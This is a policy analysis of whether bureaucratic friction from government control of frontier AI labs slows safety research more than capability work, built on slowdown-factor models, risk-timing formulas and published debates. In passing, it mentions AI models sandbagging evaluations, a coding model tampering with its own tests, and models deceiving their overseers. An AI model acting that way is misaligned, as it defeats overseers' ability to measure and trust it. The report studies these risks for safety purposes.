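# Whether bureaucratic friction slows AI safety work as much as capability work

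## What government control, friction and safety work mean here

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI systems; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several politicians and writers want the US government to take full or partial control of them. This would probably slow their work, because governments must follow rules for buying, hiring and making decisions that private companies can often skip. But some of that work makes AI more powerful and some makes it safer, and the rules might not slow both equally.

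Suppose the government takes over a laboratory. A training run that used to take four months from plan to finished model now takes eight, because the chips need a public tender, new engineers need security clearance and three offices have to sign the plan. If the model is dangerous, the delay gives safety researchers four more months to prepare for it, but they work under the same rules. If their experiments also take twice as long, the extra months help much less than they seem to. If their experiments take four times as long, the laboratory may be less prepared for the dangerous model than it would have been under private control.

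### Capability work and safety work

Capability work is the research, engineering and computing that make AI systems able to do more. A typical example is training a new model on more chips and data so that it can write longer programs without help. This takes very large amounts of computing power at once, the electricity to run it, and engineers who can keep the chips in use. Outside critics matter less, because if the new model writes better programs than the last one, that is fairly direct evidence that the work succeeded.

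Safety work is the collective name for evaluation, interpretability and alignment research.

- Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, especially where it could cause serious harm. A tester might spend a week finding out whether a new model can break into a practice computer network unaided. The tester needs access to the model before its release, a moderate amount of computing, and colleagues who know the dangerous subject.
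- Interpretability studies what happens inside a model and why it gives the outputs it does. A researcher might compare the model's internal activity during true answers with its activity during false ones, and look for a pattern that separates them. For this the researcher needs the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which laboratories guard closely, but usually far less computing than the training run took.
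- Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A coding model may have learned to tamper with the tests that check its programs, for instance, and a researcher tries another training method to see whether the habit goes away. Each attempt means some retraining, so alignment research can need a good deal of computing.

All three depend on outside critics more than capability work does. A new ability can be demonstrated by having the model do something earlier models could not, but the absence of a danger can't be demonstrated that way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some of the reasons. A developer, or the model itself, may deliberately underperform on a test, and researchers have no general method for putting an upper limit on what a model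 can do. A reassuring result is therefore convincing mostly after people with no stake in it have tried to overturn it.

Safety work and capability work overlap. Training models on people's ratings of their answers came largely out of alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A government can use a test of a model's hacking skill as a warning, and a capability team can use the same test as a score to improve. Purpose is the best available way to separate the two kinds of work, though people can reasonably disagree about a project's purpose.

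### Forms of government control

The simplest form of control is ownership, where the state holds some or all of a company's shares. How much ownership changes the laboratory's work depends on the terms. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. He would put any such stake in a separate public fund and cap or suspend its voting rights. Such a shareholder would not approve purchases or vet staff, so it would cause almost no delay.

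A single state-run project goes much further. Barnett and Scher write that the government could create one by nationalizing existing developers, starting an independent project of its own, or forming a public-private partnership. They consider such a project unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt, but they ask which institutions it should inherit from the companies, such as safety teams and model evaluations. They list less bureaucracy among the inducements that might bring companies in, so they don't assume that joining the state means more paperwork.

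The state can also gain control step by step, through contracts and rules, while the companies stay in private hands. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely sequence for the United States. The first stage is visibility, through compulsory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over certain training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, through classified development, dependence on defence contracts and secure facilities for selected models. Seizure is a last resort, for a crisis or if all the earlier stages fail.

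Parts of this sequence have already happened. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing but created a voluntary 30-day process for the government to examine new models through classified testing before release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks.

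In this report, "government project" means frontier AI development that a state owns or directly runs. The term excludes companies under step-by-step control, although by the stage of operational integration many of their staff would work under similar rules.

### The ownership debate in December 2026

The most prominent ownership proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a seven-member commission that would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions. Adam Thierer replied to the senator's idea in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats outright ownership and partial stakes as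 "hard" and "soft" versions of one mistake, since under both, officials would choose which technical solutions get developed. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026; Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if the two companies fail financially, the state should run their research like the national laboratories, with civil-service pay. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Of these proposals, the Schneier and Sanders plan would put researchers under government management most directly. It covers pay and congressional oversight but not the speed of research.

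The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary agreements. In late September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord containing safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he established a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force has 120 days to make recommendations, and Clayton wants a government that stays informed without "holding people back". The tasks reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* concern risks, standards and incident reporting, not ownership. Senator Sanders intends to revive a different bill in January, which would make companies suspend advanced work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented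 threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, but 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. A law that takes half of every large AI company therefore looks very unlikely while Trump is in office. A small stake seems more plausible, because Trump showed interest in one in June.

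### Friction

Friction is delay that comes from an institution's ordinary procedures and that nobody chose for safety reasons. Deliberate slowing is delay that someone chooses in order to reduce risk. It targets particular work and ends when stated conditions are met. Cases can fall between the two. The June restriction on Anthropic had a security purpose and a definite target, but it ended through private bargaining, with no public test for the company to pass.

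Purchasing rules and security clearance are two of the main sources of friction in a government project. Purchasing rules generally require a public body to justify what it buys, invite competing offers and keep records that an auditor can check. These rules are meant to prevent waste and favouritism, but they add time to any purchase, whether it is a data centre or a month of rented computing. Security clearance is the background investigation a person must pass before seeing classified material. It delays new staff and can shut out a foreign researcher or a university critic altogether.

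Hierarchy adds delay because a proposal has to pass through several managers, each further from the work than the last. Those managers may also favour projects they can follow from a distance. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word legibility for a related idea. Applied to research, it means how easily a distant manager can measure and compare a piece of work. A rising test score is much more legible than a hunch about what goes on inside a model.

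Large companies also have purchasing departments, locked rooms and middle managers, so friction is best measured by comparing a laboratory with the added government procedures to the same laboratory without them. The slowdown factor is how many times as long a piece of work takes with friction as without it. An evaluation that would take two weeks in a company but takes six in a ministry has a factor of 3, and a factor of 1 means no delay.

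### Where the question arises

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, comes close to the question. It considers whether to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The relevant passage is about the lead, the time between one developer reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching it. A country with a long lead has more room to slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. Pooling all Western computing power would lengthen the American lead over China, other things being equal. But the note lists several factors that might slow the merged project. The first is bureaucracy, because a centralized project "would probably be more bureaucratic". Others include reduced innovation and Chinese interference, such as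 a blockade of Taiwan.

In that argument, Hadshar and Davidson consider bureaucracy only as a drag on American AI development as a whole, and don't ask which work inside the project it would slow. This matters because they value a lead for the time it leaves for safety, and the value of a six-month lead depends on how much safety work the project can finish in six months. A merged project with a shorter lead and quick safety teams could finish more of that work than one with a longer lead whose safety teams spend most of it waiting for approvals.

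The note identifies other ways a merger could weaken safety work. Competing companies have reasons to publish safety research and scrutinise each other's systems, and a single project would leave fewer outside experts able to expose malpractice. Safety work could suffer in these ways even if the project had no paperwork. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, though they say they are very uncertain.

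### Equal delay, or more for one side

Friction might slow capability work and safety work equally if every team buys through the same office, waits for the same clearances and reports to the same managers. The best measure of friction's effect is the safety margin, which is the safety progress achieved by the time a dangerous capability arrives, minus the progress needed by then. Equal delay could still change the margin, because it also depends on how much safety work remained at the start and on whether researchers outside the project keep their old pace.

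Friction might instead slow safety work more. A capability team can plan one enormous purchase a year ahead and report its results as scores. Safety researchers more often need small things at short notice and help from outsiders without clearance, and their findings can be hard for a distant manager to understand. Politics could add to the imbalance. Forethought suggests that slowing down at the crucial time might be harder for a project founded partly to beat China, and leaders under that pressure would probably remove obstacles to capability work first. If friction does slow safety work more, the delay could leave the world less safe than no delay would.

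Friction could also plausibly slow capability work more than safety work. Frontier training needs data centres, power supplies and contracts worth billions of dollars, all of which attract auditors, objectors and legislators. A dozen interpretability researchers with a finished model need very little of that. If capability work has the larger slowdown factor, friction acts as a crude, unintended safety measure, and simplifying the purchasing rules could reduce safety.

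Friction may also slow some kinds of safety work more than others. Governments tend to ask for evaluations early, and evaluation appears in the first stage of the sequence in The Cairo Review. Officials who want a test result before a release date have a strong reason to hurry the testers. They may see no urgency in an interpretability project with no release date. If the test was classified, a critic without clearance cannot check how well it was done.

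## When a general slowdown changes the safety margin

The simple arithmetic model below, which is this report's own, shows when the extra time from friction makes up for slower safety work. It leaves out a great deal, but it shows which facts about friction matter most.

### A simple model

Suppose capability grows by c units a year towards a level K, at which AI systems become dangerous, while safety work advances by s units a year. The units are arbitrary. Without friction, capability reaches K after K/c years, and by then safety researchers have made sK/c units of progress.

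Friction divides both rates by a slowdown factor. Call the factor for capability work f_c and the factor for safety work f_s, so that capability grows by c/f_c units a year and safety work by s/f_s. Then:

- time until the dangerous level = K·f_c/c
- safety progress by then = (s/f_s) · (K·f_c/c) = (sK/c) · (f_c/f_s)

The term sK/c is the work the researchers would have done without friction, so friction changes their progress only through the ratio f_c/f_s. When the two factors are equal, the ratio is 1, and by the time the dangerous level is reached, the researchers have done as much work as they would have without friction.

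If K = 100, c = 25 and s = 10, the dangerous level is four years away. The table compares that case with three others in which capability work takes 1.5 times as long. The last column adds 2 units a year of safety work by people outside the project, who work at the same pace with or without the friction.

| Case | f_c | f_s | Years until the dangerous level | Safety progress inside the project | Total with outside work |
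|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 1 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 48 |
| Equal friction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 40 | 52 |
| More friction for safety work | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 42 |
| No friction for safety work | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 60 | 72 |

If f_s is 2, the safety researchers have six years instead of four but work at half speed. At 5 units a year, they complete 30 units of work, a quarter less than the 40 they would have completed without the delay. If friction doesn't slow them at all, the two extra years let them complete 50% more than they would have without the delay.

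If people need 50 units of safety progress by the time the dangerous level arrives, the project's own researchers leave a safety margin of −10 without friction, −10 with equal friction and −20 if f_s is 2. Friction doesn't change how much progress people need, so its effect on the margin is the same whatever that amount is. But whether the effect matters depends on the amount, since people are safe in all four cases if 25 units are enough and in none if they need 100.

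Friction from a government takeover doesn't reduce the safety work researchers have already finished. Suppose the takeover comes after two years, with capability at 50 and safety work at 20. If friction then slows capability work by a factor of 1.5 and safety work by a factor of 2, the remaining 50 units of capability take three years, and researchers add 15 units of safety work in that time. They end with 35, compared with 30 if the friction had been there from the start. A late takeover can therefore do less harm or less good than an early one.

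If only the project's own safety work counts, whether friction raises or lowers the safety margin doesn't depend on K, c or s. Two people who agree about f_c/f_s should therefore agree on whether friction helps, even if one expects dangerous AI in two years and the other in twenty.

### Safety work outside the project

Equal friction raises the total from 48 to 52 units. The project's own researchers still do 40 units, so the whole gain comes from outsiders, who work at full pace for six years instead of four.

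An outsider in this sense is anyone whose pace doesn't depend on the project's paperwork. This may include university researchers, foreign institutes, legislators, and companies that fix vulnerable software before an AI system can attack it. A delay to the project gives outsiders more time to prepare, even if the cause is purely administrative. For example, if AI would reach a dangerous level in four years, a legislature that needs five years to pass an AI law would be a year late, but a two-year delay to the project would let it finish a year early.

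If outsiders contribute o units a year, friction worsens the margin only when

f_s > s·f_c / (s − o·(f_c − 1))

With the numbers above, the threshold is 15/9, or about 1.67. Safety work can therefore slow down slightly more than capability work (by a factor of 1.67 against 1.5) before the margin gets worse. The threshold rises quickly with f_c, to 2.5 when capability work takes twice as long and 5 when it takes three times as long. At six times as long, outsiders alone would do 48 units during the wait, so the total would be no lower than before even if safety work inside the project stopped completely.

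This probably makes friction look better than it is, because few outsiders are that independent. An academic who studies the project's models has to ask the project for access, so friction slows the academic too. A secretive project might shut such people out. Losing their 2 units a year would reduce the total under equal friction to 40, compared with the original 48.

A delay also gives people outside the project more time to advance AI capability. For example, chips get cheaper while the project waits for permits. Suppose that 5 of the 25 units of yearly capability growth come from better chips, which friction in the project does not affect. With both factors at 1.5, capability grows by about 18.3 units a year and reaches the dangerous level after about 5.5 years instead of 6. Total safety progress is then about 47.3 units, slightly less than without friction. In general, equal friction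 helps only if outsiders do a larger share of the safety work than of the capability work. In this example, they do a sixth of the safety work and a fifth of the capability work.

All these figures hold only if the project reaches the dangerous level first. A rival developer without the friction could still get there after four years.

### Whether slower progress favours safety research

The debate over general slowdowns began before OpenAI was founded. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether slower economic growth would make safe AI more likely to arrive before unsafe AI. He thought it would, because the two kinds of research proceed differently.

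Some research is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, as in a long proof. Other research is parallel, so many people can work on separate pieces at once. Yudkowsky expected safety research to be more mathematical and to depend more on insights that build on one another. He thought developers of unsafe AI could assemble it from many separate pieces and make more use of raw computing power. A fast-growing economy supplies more people and chips, which helps parallel work most, while slower growth gives the few people working on the serial problem more years to solve it. Yudkowsky did not recommend deliberately slowing the economy, because he thought anyone who tried would have very little effect.

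Katja Grace, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, replied that growth should help serial work even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else. When an economy grows and its population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. Work that once took several researchers can fit into one career, so nobody has to hand it over to a successor who starts out knowing nothing about it. Someone with a self-driving car, for example, can think about a proof on the way to the office. On this view, growth brings the deadline closer but also lets safety researchers do more in each year before it.

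Yudkowsky and Grace differ over how a slowdown affects the individual researcher, and the effect of friction depends on this too. Yudkowsky's argument requires a slowdown that takes away helpers and chips but doesn't slow each person's thinking. Some friction works this way. For example, a theorist who needs only a whiteboard doesn't have to file purchase requests, so her slowdown factor is close to 1 even in a very bureaucratic laboratory.

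Much safety work consists of experiments, however, and friction can slow serial experiments more than independent ones. Suppose a researcher has twelve experiments, each of which takes a month to get approved and a month to run. If the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last, she has to wait for approval before every one, and the series takes 24 months instead of 12. If the experiments are independent, she can request all twelve approvals at once and finish in 13 months. The slowdown factor is 2 for the serial experiments and about 1.1 for the independent ones. So if safety research is more serial than capability work, as Yudkowsky believed, requiring approval at every step would slow safety research more, which supports the opposite of his conclusion.

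Grace's argument applies more directly to friction, which is close to the reverse of economic growth because it reduces what each person gets done in a year. It would also reduce what safety researchers get done if they had to use the same offices and forms as everyone else, as they probably would in a government project.

Safety work also varies in how serial it is. Evaluation is largely parallel, since twenty testers can try twenty attacks on a model in the same week. Alignment research is more serial when researchers design each new training method in response to the failure of the last one. In that case, repeated approvals would delay alignment research more than evaluation.

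Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, appears to doubt that safety research is any less parallelizable than other AI research. If he is right, the way the two kinds of research proceed gives no reason to expect f_s and f_c to differ, and the case for treating an equal delay as neutral gets stronger. Wiblin and Harris (2019) published an interview with him, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, while he was working at OpenAI. In it, Wiblin asked whether people should be happy if all AI progress, safety and capability alike, went 20 percent faster.

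Christiano answered that it "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective" (transcript in Bensinger 2019, *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*). He thought faster progress would mostly bring everything forward together. He allowed for smaller effects, such as how much computing hardware exists when powerful AI arrives and what political changes have happened by then, but found it hard to tell whether they are good or bad. These effects are of the same kind as the outside work in the model, where equal friction either added 4 units to 48 or removed slightly less than 1, depending on the chips. Bensinger disagrees and would count it as bad news if AI progress had sped up across the board. Wiblin said in the interview that people vary quite a bit on this.

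Christiano cares more about what he calls differential progress. He separates work that mainly changes when things become possible from work that changes the direction of development. The average piece of AI work barely changes the direction, practically by definition, because adding a bit more of everything only moves the date. On this view, someone who wants to improve the long-term outcome has to choose problems carefully.

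### Differential technological development

This idea is part of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, adopted the term in its work on which areas of science might be promising to speed up and which might create more risk if they went faster. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), several years of such development "could be quite valuable" in a world where AI could soon transform the economy.

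Inside a government project, differential development would mean raising the ratio f_c/f_s. Suppose both factors start at 1.5 and the government creates a fast purchasing route for safety researchers only, which lowers f_s to 1. The progress they make before capabilities reach the dangerous level rises from 40 units to 60. If the government instead abolishes the purchasing rules for everyone, both factors fall to 1, the dangerous level arrives two years sooner, and safety progress stays at 40 units. The two reforms would look equally helpful to a safety team on the day they took effect, but only the first increases the progress the team makes by the dangerous level, because the second speeds up capability work too.

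### Risks of waiting and risks of arriving

The safety margin covers only the danger that comes with reaching the dangerous level. People face other dangers before then, and a delay prolongs those dangers.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation, and it grows with the time spent there. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving into a new situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. The total danger of a transition doesn't generally depend on how long it takes, so there is no presumption for or against postponing it.

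A uniform delay would be bad if all the danger were state risk, because people would be exposed for longer. If it were all transition risk, the delay would be neutral in itself and would help only if people were better prepared by the end of it, which is what the safety margin measures.

AI has state risks too. Suppose the project has trained a model that can break into power grids and is keeping it secured until a replacement with better safeguards is ready. Thieves might copy the model's weights in any month of the wait, so friction that delays the replacement adds danger, even if the project never releases the model.

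Open Philanthropy tried to quantify the trade-off between AI and other dangers, using a survey from a 2008 Oxford conference. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points of that from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy spread the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make the remaining risks negligible. Under these assumptions, each year sooner that AI arrives removes about 0.16 percentage points of other risk.

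In the worked example, the two extra years would add about 0.33 points of other risk, so the delay reduces total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI from 5 percent to below about 4.67 percent. With equal friction and no outside work, the researchers are no better prepared after six years than they would have been after four, so the delay only adds 0.33 points of risk. Open Philanthropy also considers someone who believes that 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI. A year of delay would then reduce that risk by an average of 0.125 points, which is less than the other risk it would add, even though nothing has slowed the safety researchers.

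These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the risk from AI were as large as all the other risks combined, a year's delay would have to reduce it by about 1.2 percent of its size, or by 0.12 percent if it were ten times as large. People who think AI is by far the greatest danger can therefore accept a delay that improves preparation only very slightly, but it must improve it. Open Philanthropy has little confidence in the survey figures, and a 2008 conference is a weak basis for a decision today. The point that waiting has its own risks doesn't depend on those figures, and Bostrom likewise treats the choice as one between different risky paths in his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

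### The formal version

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out the mathematics for technology as a whole. They write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe at that level. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They write Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. The total risk from passing through a range of technology levels is then

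X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

and the chance of surviving it is e^(−X). The speed stands below the line because a society that advances quickly spends less time at each dangerous level. A uniform slowdown by a factor f multiplies the risk from any given range by f, so friction of 1.5 means half as much risk again.

For state risks, speeding up technology as a whole lowers total risk unless catastrophe is certain eventually, in which case total risk stays the same. The effect can be small. In one example, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and rising by 2 percent annually, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

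For transition risks they let the hazard rate depend on speed as well, by multiplying it by Ȧ^ζ. The exponent ζ expresses whether several advances at once are more dangerous than the same advances one after another. In a range of technology levels, with safety policy held fixed, a slowdown by a factor f then multiplies the risk by f^(1−ζ). If f is 1.5, the results are:

- With ζ = 0, speed has no influence on the hazard rate, and total risk rises by half. This is the pure state risk again.
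- With ζ = 1, total risk stays the same. The economist Charles Jones has a model of this kind, which compares new technologies to rounds of Russian roulette: the number of rounds matters and the pause between them doesn't.
- With ζ = 2, total risk falls by a third, because advances that come one at a time are much safer than advances that come together.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2025 slides give building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of transition risk. Nobody has measured ζ for AI. A value above 1 seems plausible if two new models released in the same month would stretch the same few evaluators, and in that case even a uniform delay would do some good.

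Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Total danger may first rise and then fall, and growth brings the safer period forward. For transition risks, this extra spending can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1. If society is already sacrificing some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk whenever ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1). Here β measures how strongly risk falls when people give up consumption, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the limit on ζ is 3.

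That result assumes that governments respond to danger as well as they can, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that a bad enough policy failure could overturn the result. The assumption fits poorly with a project that has a lot of friction, because an agency that takes a year to approve an evaluation may well take a year to approve a safety measure too.

Their main result also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up or slow down together. They give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x is a multiplier that shrinks as safety measures improve independently of technology, as (1 + t)^(−2) after t years. For example, if technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite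 and the chance of survival is zero. If it slows to the fourth root of 1 + t, the chance of survival rises to about 26 percent. Slowing capability work is clearly good in this case, where friction doesn't affect safety work.

A government AI project would slow one technology in one country, but not nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, so it doesn't fit the balanced case very well. The formal results are still useful for friction because they show that a uniform slowdown has no general tendency to make people safer. The exceptions come from safety measures that keep their own pace or from advances that are more dangerous together. According to the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This doesn't rule out that AI is now progressing faster than that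 rate.

### Where the simple model could mislead

Some safety work needs the latest models. A researcher can't study how a model deceives its overseers until a model can do so. Suppose this work can begin only when capability reaches 80. Without friction, researchers then have 0.8 years before capability reaches the dangerous level, and at 10 units of work a year they do 8 units.

A two-year delay that affects only capability work gives researchers more time for this kind of work only if it comes after capability reaches 80. If it comes before, because a data centre is waiting for a building permit, they still have 0.8 years and still do 8 units. If it comes afterwards, because the next training run is waiting for approval, they have 2.8 years and do 28 units. The model treats these two delays as equal. Open Philanthropy similarly notes that preparation may be more effective in years when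 AI is further along. Since nobody chooses when friction occurs, much of the delay may come too early to help.

Safety work can also make AI more capable. In the interview about AI safety, Wiblin summarised DeepMind researcher Pushmeet Kohli's view that the line between safety research and other research is blurry, because a more reliable system is also more capable. Christiano agreed that the two are closely linked, but he thought that people who care about the long term should focus on problems that companies don't have to solve to sell their products. For example, a system that understands its users perfectly but isn't trying to help them might sell very well for a while, whereas a developer will fix a chatbot that misunderstands its users because it loses customers.

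Suppose each unit of safety work also adds half a unit of capability, so the 25 units of yearly growth consist of 20 from capability work and 5 from safety work. Equal friction still cancels out. When f_c is 1.5 and f_s is 2, the safety researchers finish 31.6 units, slightly more than the 30 in the original example, because their own slowness delays the dangerous level a little further. If f_c stays at 1.5 and friction doesn't slow safety work, they finish 54.5 units instead of 60, because their faster work brings the dangerous level closer. The overlap reduces the effect of unequal friction in both directions, though most of the effect remains in this example. The effect would be smaller still for work that adds more to capability than to safety, and some of that work arguably shouldn't count as safety work at all.

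Capability has often grown in jumps, and a safety team may spend two years on an idea that fails and then solve its problem in a month. Even with such uneven progress, if friction slows both kinds of work by the same factor, events happen in the same order, as in a film played at two-thirds speed. Safety research will therefore have made the same progress by the time capability reaches the dangerous level.

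The shape does matter when the factors differ. Suppose safety research has diminishing returns, so that progress after t years is 20 times the square root of t. Without friction, this again gives 40 units after four years. With f_c at 1.5 and f_s at 2, the researchers do three years' worth of work in six years and finish 34.6 units. If friction doesn't slow them, they finish 49. Suppose instead that each discovery makes the next one easier, and progress is 2.5 times the square of t. The total without friction is still 40, but the other two become 22.5 and 90. Unequal friction therefore has the largest effect in a young field where early results open up many new ones. Open Philanthropy considers both increasing and diminishing returns possible for work on AI risk, and nobody has settled which is right.

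A unit of progress may also be worth much more at some points than at others. A method that stops a model from deceiving people in nine situations out of ten may be of little use if the tenth is the one where the model can do real harm. Suppose the method works only once researchers have put in 35 units. They would finish it in time with no friction or with equal friction. With f_s at 2, they would have put in only 30 units when capabilities reached the dangerous level, and the method would not work yet. The extra 20 units they would gain from a complete exemption would not make this method any safer.

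## Deliberate slowing and institutional delay compared

A laboratory can lose six months because its leaders stopped training to study a worrying model, or because a government purchasing office took that long to process its chip order. These delays differ in five ways that affect how much safety work gets done in the meantime.

| | Deliberate slowing | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| What it slows | Work that someone considers dangerous, such as one training run | Any work that goes through the same offices, including safety work |
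| Stage | Ideally just after a dangerous capability appears | Every stage, starting with the first purchase |
| What ends it | Meeting a stated condition, such as repairing an insecure test environment | Reaching the front of the queue |
| Use of the time | Studying and fixing the problem behind the halt | Mostly waiting |
| Reversal | The people who ordered it can lift it within a day | Officials have to change rules, hire staff or grant exemptions |

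The column on deliberate slowing describes a pause that goes as planned. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but their pauses only partly matched that description.

### When a pause is most useful

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains a detailed argument about the stage at which to pause. It divides AI development into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any further time they wait before deploying it. During Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which algorithms AGI will use. During Phase 2 they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it as a research assistant. Bostrom therefore expects safety progress in Phase 2 to start fast and then slow down:

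- For the first weeks or months it is very rapid.
- For about another year it is still fast, although researchers have already solved the easiest problems.
- For several years after that it is about as fast as in Phase 1.
- From then on it is very slow and consists of fundamental research.

Waiting has a cost in this model, because people go on dying of disease and old age. Bostrom begins with a simpler case in which safety improves at a steady rate. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, so the yearly death rate m₀ is 1/40. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases and reduce the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is then

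t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For a launch that would carry a 50 percent risk today, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

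The longest waits are justified when safety progress is moderately slow. Waiting achieves little if safety work hardly reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if it reduces the risk very quickly.

Under the formula, friction also makes the launch more dangerous, even if a planner extends the pause by the ideal amount. Suppose safety work would cut the risk by 50 percent a year, and friction halves its speed. The best wait grows from 3.9 to 5.9 years, and the risk at launch almost doubles, to 6.5 percent.

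Bostrom then adds the two phases. His tables cover eight scenarios, with AGI available now or in 5, 10 or 20 years, and initial risks from 1 to 99 percent. Over much of that range, the best plan is a short pause at the start of Phase 2, often of months or a few years. After that, the extra safety no longer makes up for the deaths during the wait. If the planner can also shorten Phase 1, doing so is often best. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years after the start. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A government project with a lot of friction would be slow from the beginning, and if politicians became impatient near the end, it might rush the stage where a pause would help most.

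### Objections to Bostrom's model

These results depend on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people alive today. On this view, human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. In his simplest calculation, launching superintelligence raises people's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. Someone who also values future generations would wait much longer, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be justified on such a view.

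Many living people also want humanity to continue after they die, but the calculation gives this wish no weight. Bostrom thinks people's concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old care about grandchildren who have time to wait, while the young care about grandparents who don't. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to control everyone. And it treats longer lives through ordinary medicine as a variation on the main case, although a medical breakthrough would make waiting less harmful.

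The objections apply mainly to the length of the pause. Bostrom's claim about timing rests on a different assumption, that safety research speeds up once the real system exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Researchers evidently learn things from a real system that they can't learn from its predecessors. But nobody has measured how much faster safety work becomes, and the increase may be much smaller than Bostrom expects.

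Someone who rejects the person-affecting perspective may not mind an early delay either, as long as a later pause is still possible. A later pause may not be possible if a rival is close behind.

### How friction uses up a lead

Suppose a rival will reach the dangerous level at year 5, whatever the project does. Safety researchers make 10 units of progress a year before their own project reaches that level and 40 units a year afterwards, because they can then study the real system. Without friction, the project reaches that level at year 4 with 40 units of progress. It pauses for a year, adds 40 more and has 80 when the rival reaches the same level.

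If friction slows everything in the project by a factor of 1.2, the project arrives at year 4.8, again with 40 units. Only 0.2 years of the lead remain, and safety work produces 33 units a year instead of 40, so the researchers add about 7 units and finish with 47.

| Case | Arrival at the dangerous level | Safety progress on arrival | Safety progress by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction, then a pause until year 5 | Year 4 | 40 | 80 |
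| Friction of 1.2 for all work | Year 4.8 | 40 | 47 |
| Friction of 1.2 for capability work only | Year 4.8 | 48 | 56 |
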